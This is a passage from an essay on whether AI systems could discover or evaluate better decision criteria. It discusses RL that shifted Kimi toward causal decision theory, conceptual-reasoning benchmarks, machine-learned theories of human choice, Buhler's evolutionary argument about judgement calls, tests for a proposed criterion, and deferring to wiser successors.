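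Training can also change which theory a model endorses without giving it any argument for that theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Each attempt's score was the average it would earn against the other attempts in its group of 16.

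Suppose 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, averaging 0.47 points, while each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, averaging 1.6. Training therefore reinforces defection. If this continues until every attempt defects, each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions, its answer changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and on 2 it changed the other way. The researchers stress that they designed the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and that it could be much weaker in ordinary training. A commenter who prefers a rival of causal decision theory thought the rival should probably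 recommend defection in this game too. If so, the model learned a reasonable move for this game and also picked up a general theory.

Researchers have tried scoring arguments because nobody can score the conclusions. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* describes philosophy and forecasts of the far future as fields with no agreed method for reaching the correct conclusion, and suggests that judging an argument in context is easier than judging the conclusion. The current dataset has 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, with expert ratings of each argument. A model scores well if its ratings match the experts'.

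Cooper and colleagues combine this test with DTBench and a test of consistency. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100, and they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers tentatively expect scores on the argument test to start getting close to the maximum in about a year.

To get a perfect score on the argument test, a model would have to reproduce the human ratings, nearly all of which include the judgement of one researcher, Emery Cooper. Other experts who rated some of the same arguments agreed with her fairly well, so the ratings reflect more than her own taste. But a model that noticed a flaw all of them had missed would lose marks for it. That penalty matters a great deal if the aim is to surpass the experts, though it matters little while models are still worse judges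 than they are.

Human ratings can still improve a model's judgement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple training on rated critiques made a model better at evaluating them. The improvement remained after the critiques were rewritten, so it did not come only from superficial features such as style. Most of the improvement was in spotting poor critiques, many of them written by models. That would help people discard hundreds of bad proposals for a new criterion, but it would help less in choosing between two good proposals that each face a serious objection.

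### Machine-made theories of how people choose

Machine learning has already produced a new theory of choice, but it describes how people choose rather than how they should choose. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson et al. (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice and searched for the theory that best predicted people's answers.

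They started from a version of expected utility theory that allows for inconsistency:

probability of choosing A = e^(η × EU(A)) ÷ (e^(η × EU(A)) + e^(η × EU(B)))

Here EU is the expected utility of a gamble, and η measures how reliably people choose the gamble with the higher EU. Suppose people choose between a 20% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of $50, and utility equals the dollar amount. The expected utilities are 20 and 40. If η is 0, people choose at random. If η is 0.05, 73% choose the second gamble, and if η is 0.2, 98% do.

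Earlier researchers had proposed specific formulas for utility. Peterson et al. used a neural network to find the utility function that best fitted people's choices, then relaxed the other assumptions one at a time. The most flexible model, in which the value of one gamble could depend on the other, predicted choices best. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the resulting theory is that people use a mixture of strategies from earlier theories, and the mixture depends on details such as a gamble's largest and smallest prizes.

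The psychologists Sudeep Bhatia and Lisheng He concluded, in a summary reprinted in the NOMIS Foundation's *Machine-generated theories of human decision-making*, that researchers could outsource generating theories to algorithms. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They trained a network on an older set of laboratory choices, then tested it on new laboratory choices and on choices from the experiment, which covered over 13,000 problems but was conducted online. The network's squared error was about five times as large on the online choices as on the new laboratory ones. Networks trained on the online data also did worse on the laboratory data.

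Much of the difference seems to come from carelessness among the online participants. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, they split more evenly between the two than the laboratory participants did. A model in which some people guessed and the rest chose with extra noise accounted for more than half of the difference.

A theory of how people choose can't serve as a decision criterion, because it has to predict their mistakes too. Suppose gamble A pays $20 on heads and $10 on tails, while B pays $15 on heads and $10 on tails. If 30% of tired participants choose B, an accurate descriptive theory has to predict 30%, but a decision criterion should imply that everyone who chose B made a mistake. More data would make the prediction more accurate without providing any reason to choose B. Peterson et al. wrote that turning their theory into a normative one would also take human ingenuity.

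### Buhler's argument about judgement calls

People's considered judgements might seem a better guide than their choices in an online experiment. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Jim Buhler gives a reason to distrust even considered judgements when they concern the far future. He calls an intuition a judgement call if the available evidence neither clearly supports it nor clearly undermines it. His argument is:

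1. Beliefs about which actions improve the long-term future depend decisively on judgement calls.
2. Nothing in evolution, even indirectly, selected against people who made the wrong judgement calls about this.
3. Therefore nobody is justified in having a view on which actions those are.

For the first premise, he lists what someone would have to weigh to decide whether preventing human extinction is good overall. The list includes whether people will stop farming animals, whether computers could suffer, and whether another civilisation would replace humanity and behave better or worse. Two careful people could agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions.

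One reply to the second premise is that good judgement about the far future could be a by-product of abilities that evolution did select for, such as general intelligence. Buhler thinks this would be a lucky coincidence. That response can't be the whole answer, because evolution didn't select for understanding quantum mechanics either. Physicists succeeded because they could use experiments to correct their mistakes, so the argument is strongest where mistakes can't later be corrected. Buhler accepts something similar about elections, where the second premise fails because forecasters have track records.

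Another commenter questions whether a belief needs this kind of history. Some philosophers hold that if something seems true to you, that is already some reason to believe it. Buhler had assumed that a justified belief must track the truth better than chance. That seems reasonable when the belief will guide policy, but it is an assumption about justification rather than a finding about evolution.

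The argument about the far future may also apply to decision criteria, although Buhler does not extend it to them. Suppose a group of 1,000 foragers can live in one of two valleys. In the first, the population grows by 10% every year. In the second, it doubles in good years and falls by 60% in bad ones, which are equally common. The second valley has the higher average growth, at 20% a year. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, the group would number about 6,700 in the first valley and about 107 in the second. Evolution would favour people who felt that the safer valley was the right choice. Their descendants might then find the cautious rule appealing even for a decision that a government will make only once. This history would not justify using the rule there, but it isn't evidence against the rule either, since a belief can be true whatever caused it.

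A model trained on human judgement seems likely to inherit the problem in any judgement it gets only from people, though this is an inference. Suppose people overestimate the chance that some policy will turn out well in the long run by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between individuals. One person's expected squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. Averaging the estimates of 10,000 people reduces this to 100.04, because it removes nearly all of the individual variation but none of the shared error.

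There is some evidence that models absorb human habits of choice. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested language models for framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, and suggests that the models may have learned them from patterns in human language.

Developers could try to correct the judgements before training a model on them. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* discusses a proposal of this kind by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg. For decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, they would survey people about which features matter, such as medical compatibility and time on the waiting list, and remove the influence of features such as race from people's judgements.

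DeVita objects that moral knowledge comes from living among other people, which an AI system has not done. A narrower problem is that the correction works only where people already know what counts as a bias. Nearly everyone agrees that race should not affect who gets a kidney, but decision theorists disagree about whether caution under ambiguity is a bias, so they could not agree on whether to remove it from the training data.

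A machine would not necessarily be limited to human judgement, since it could learn from mathematics, history or its own experiments. But a developer who wanted to select models for good judgement about the far future would need some way to score it. Without one, she would fail to select for it, as evolution did.

### Ways to recognise a better criterion

If a machine proposed a new criterion, people could begin by checking which axioms it satisfies, and a program could verify this part of the work by checking the proofs. But the result depends on who chose the axioms, and counting how many a rule satisfies can rate a useless rule as highly as a serious one. A rule that always ranks all options equally satisfies eight of the nine conditions in Milnor's list, because its ranking never changes, and fails only domination. The Laplace rule also satisfies eight, and fails only column duplication.

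As the heads and tails tickets illustrated, passing a consistency test doesn't make a rule right. But if a model often fails such tests, that is a good reason to distrust its reasoning. One benchmark in the Conceptual Reasoning Index checks whether a model gives a higher probability to two things both being true than to one of them being true.

A second approach is to check the new criterion against cases on which careful people already agree. This would rule out a criterion that recommended walking into traffic, but many different rules would pass. For example, a rule could maximise expected value except in decisions that affect people born after the year 3000, where it would pick the first option alphabetically. It would pass every test that used only ordinary cases. Models that had agreed on the original Newcomb's problem disagreed on the $1,001 version, and exposing a bad criterion might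 require an equally small change to a test case.

Treating agreed verdicts as fixed can also lead people to reject the right criterion. A criterion that is better than human judgement will probably contradict some judgements that people are sure of. A panel could accept a few contradictions if the criterion came with an explanation of why people had gone wrong in those cases. But the panel would then have to judge the explanation, and an AI might produce a convincing explanation for a bad criterion.

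Simulated worlds offer a third kind of evidence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary learning agents with agents that represent their beliefs as sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst of them. The result in the title is about worst-case performance, so someone who cares about average performance could accept it and still prefer the ordinary agents.

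Simulations are more useful for eliminating criteria. If a rule did worse than a rival in every simulated world, whether judged by its average result, its worst case or its regret, its supporters would have few arguments left. They could still object that the designers had built only worlds they could imagine. A rule that was too cautious in all of those worlds might be right for one with a harmful outcome the designers didn't foresee.

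Finally, several AI systems might arrive at the same criterion. Their agreement would be stronger evidence for the criterion if they reached it independently. Suppose seven judges each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and nothing else favours either answer. If they are independent and all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^7, or about 17 to 1. If all seven copied the same source, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

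The seven models that took one box in Newcomb's problem are probably closer to the second case. Philosophers are much more divided, with about 39% choosing both boxes in a 2020 survey. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* lists several possible reasons for the models' agreement. One-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online, or human raters may have rewarded it because it sounds cooperative. One-boxing may also be correct. Agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, though the experiment with Kimi shows that an effect of training is possible.

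Researchers could make convergence more informative by training systems on different material. The training text of a historical model such as talkie ends before 1931, so it should not include Newcomb's problem. If the model could understand the problem and consistently took one box, popular opinion on the internet would not explain its choice. But the model would still have learned from people, so its choice could reflect an error they share.

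### Deferring to a wiser judge

People who can't check a criterion themselves might defer to someone wiser. A common ideal is a perfectly informed version of oneself, which DiGiovanni uses in his argument for cluelessness. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who wrote *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, denies that one should always adopt this idealised self's preferences. A critic in the comments replies that this violates the reflection principle, which is roughly that you should believe now what you know you would believe with better information. It seems odd to keep a view that you expect your wiser self to reject.

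Chappell's answer draws on Caspar Hare's case of two closed bags, each holding a holiday ticket, where you should take the bag with the extra $20. Your informed self would have no preference between the bags' contents, whichever ticket was in which bag. If you copied her lack of preference, you would ignore the extra $20, the only difference between the bags that you know about.

So whether to defer depends on what the wiser judge would say. If an AI adviser with much better information ranked waiting above launching, and the government had good reason to trust it, the government should normally wait. If the adviser would call the two options incomparable once it knew all the consequences, the government might still have a reason to prefer one of them now. Chappell adds that not knowing the distant consequences isn't a reason for either option, so the known reasons, such as saving a life,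 keep their force.

Chappell also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. The critic points out that humanity's visible effect on farmed animals is terrible, yet Chappell does not conclude that human extinction would be good. He must therefore be weighing this principle against other considerations, and the original problem was how to weigh them.

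Another way to defer is to keep civilisation going and leave the hard questions to wiser successors, whether human or artificial. This appeals to people who are unsure whether preventing extinction is good overall, because survivors can change course later and the dead cannot. Buhler argues that it rests on three assumptions:

- The successors will be more confident than we are about whether their survival is good or bad overall.
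- Their verdict will be correct.
- The benefit if they correctly find survival good will be greater than the harm if they correctly find it bad, allowing for their ability to make up for our mistake.

Some invented numbers show how the assumptions fit together. Suppose survival is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, it is worth 100 when the successors recognise this and carry on, and 0 when they wrongly wind civilisation down. If it is bad, it is worth −10 when they recognise this and stop early, and −100 when they wrongly carry on. If they judge correctly with probability r, then:

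expected value of leaving it to them = 0.5 × 100r + 0.5 × (−10r − 100(1 − r)) = 95r − 50

This is positive if r is above about 0.53, so the successors would need only be slightly better than a coin toss. They would have to be more reliable if stopping early did more harm, or was impossible because civilisation had already spread across many planets.

A defender of waiting can plausibly say that successors with far more knowledge would reach 53% on factual questions, such as whether computers can suffer, if there is some way to investigate them. It is less clear that they would do so on questions about value or the right decision criterion, where better tools may not provide any feedback. Buhler's argument would apply to the successors too, unless something had selected or trained them to judge such matters well. They might also share their predecessors' mistakes, especially if they were AI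 systems that had learned from those predecessors.

Waiting for a better criterion also has drawbacks, and weighing them requires a criterion. In the geoengineering example, warming continues while the government waits. It could fund research and run the small programme that stops at the first sign of trouble, which would keep more options open than either a full launch or doing nothing. But someone would still have to use an existing criterion to decide how much warming to accept in exchange for a better-informed decision later.
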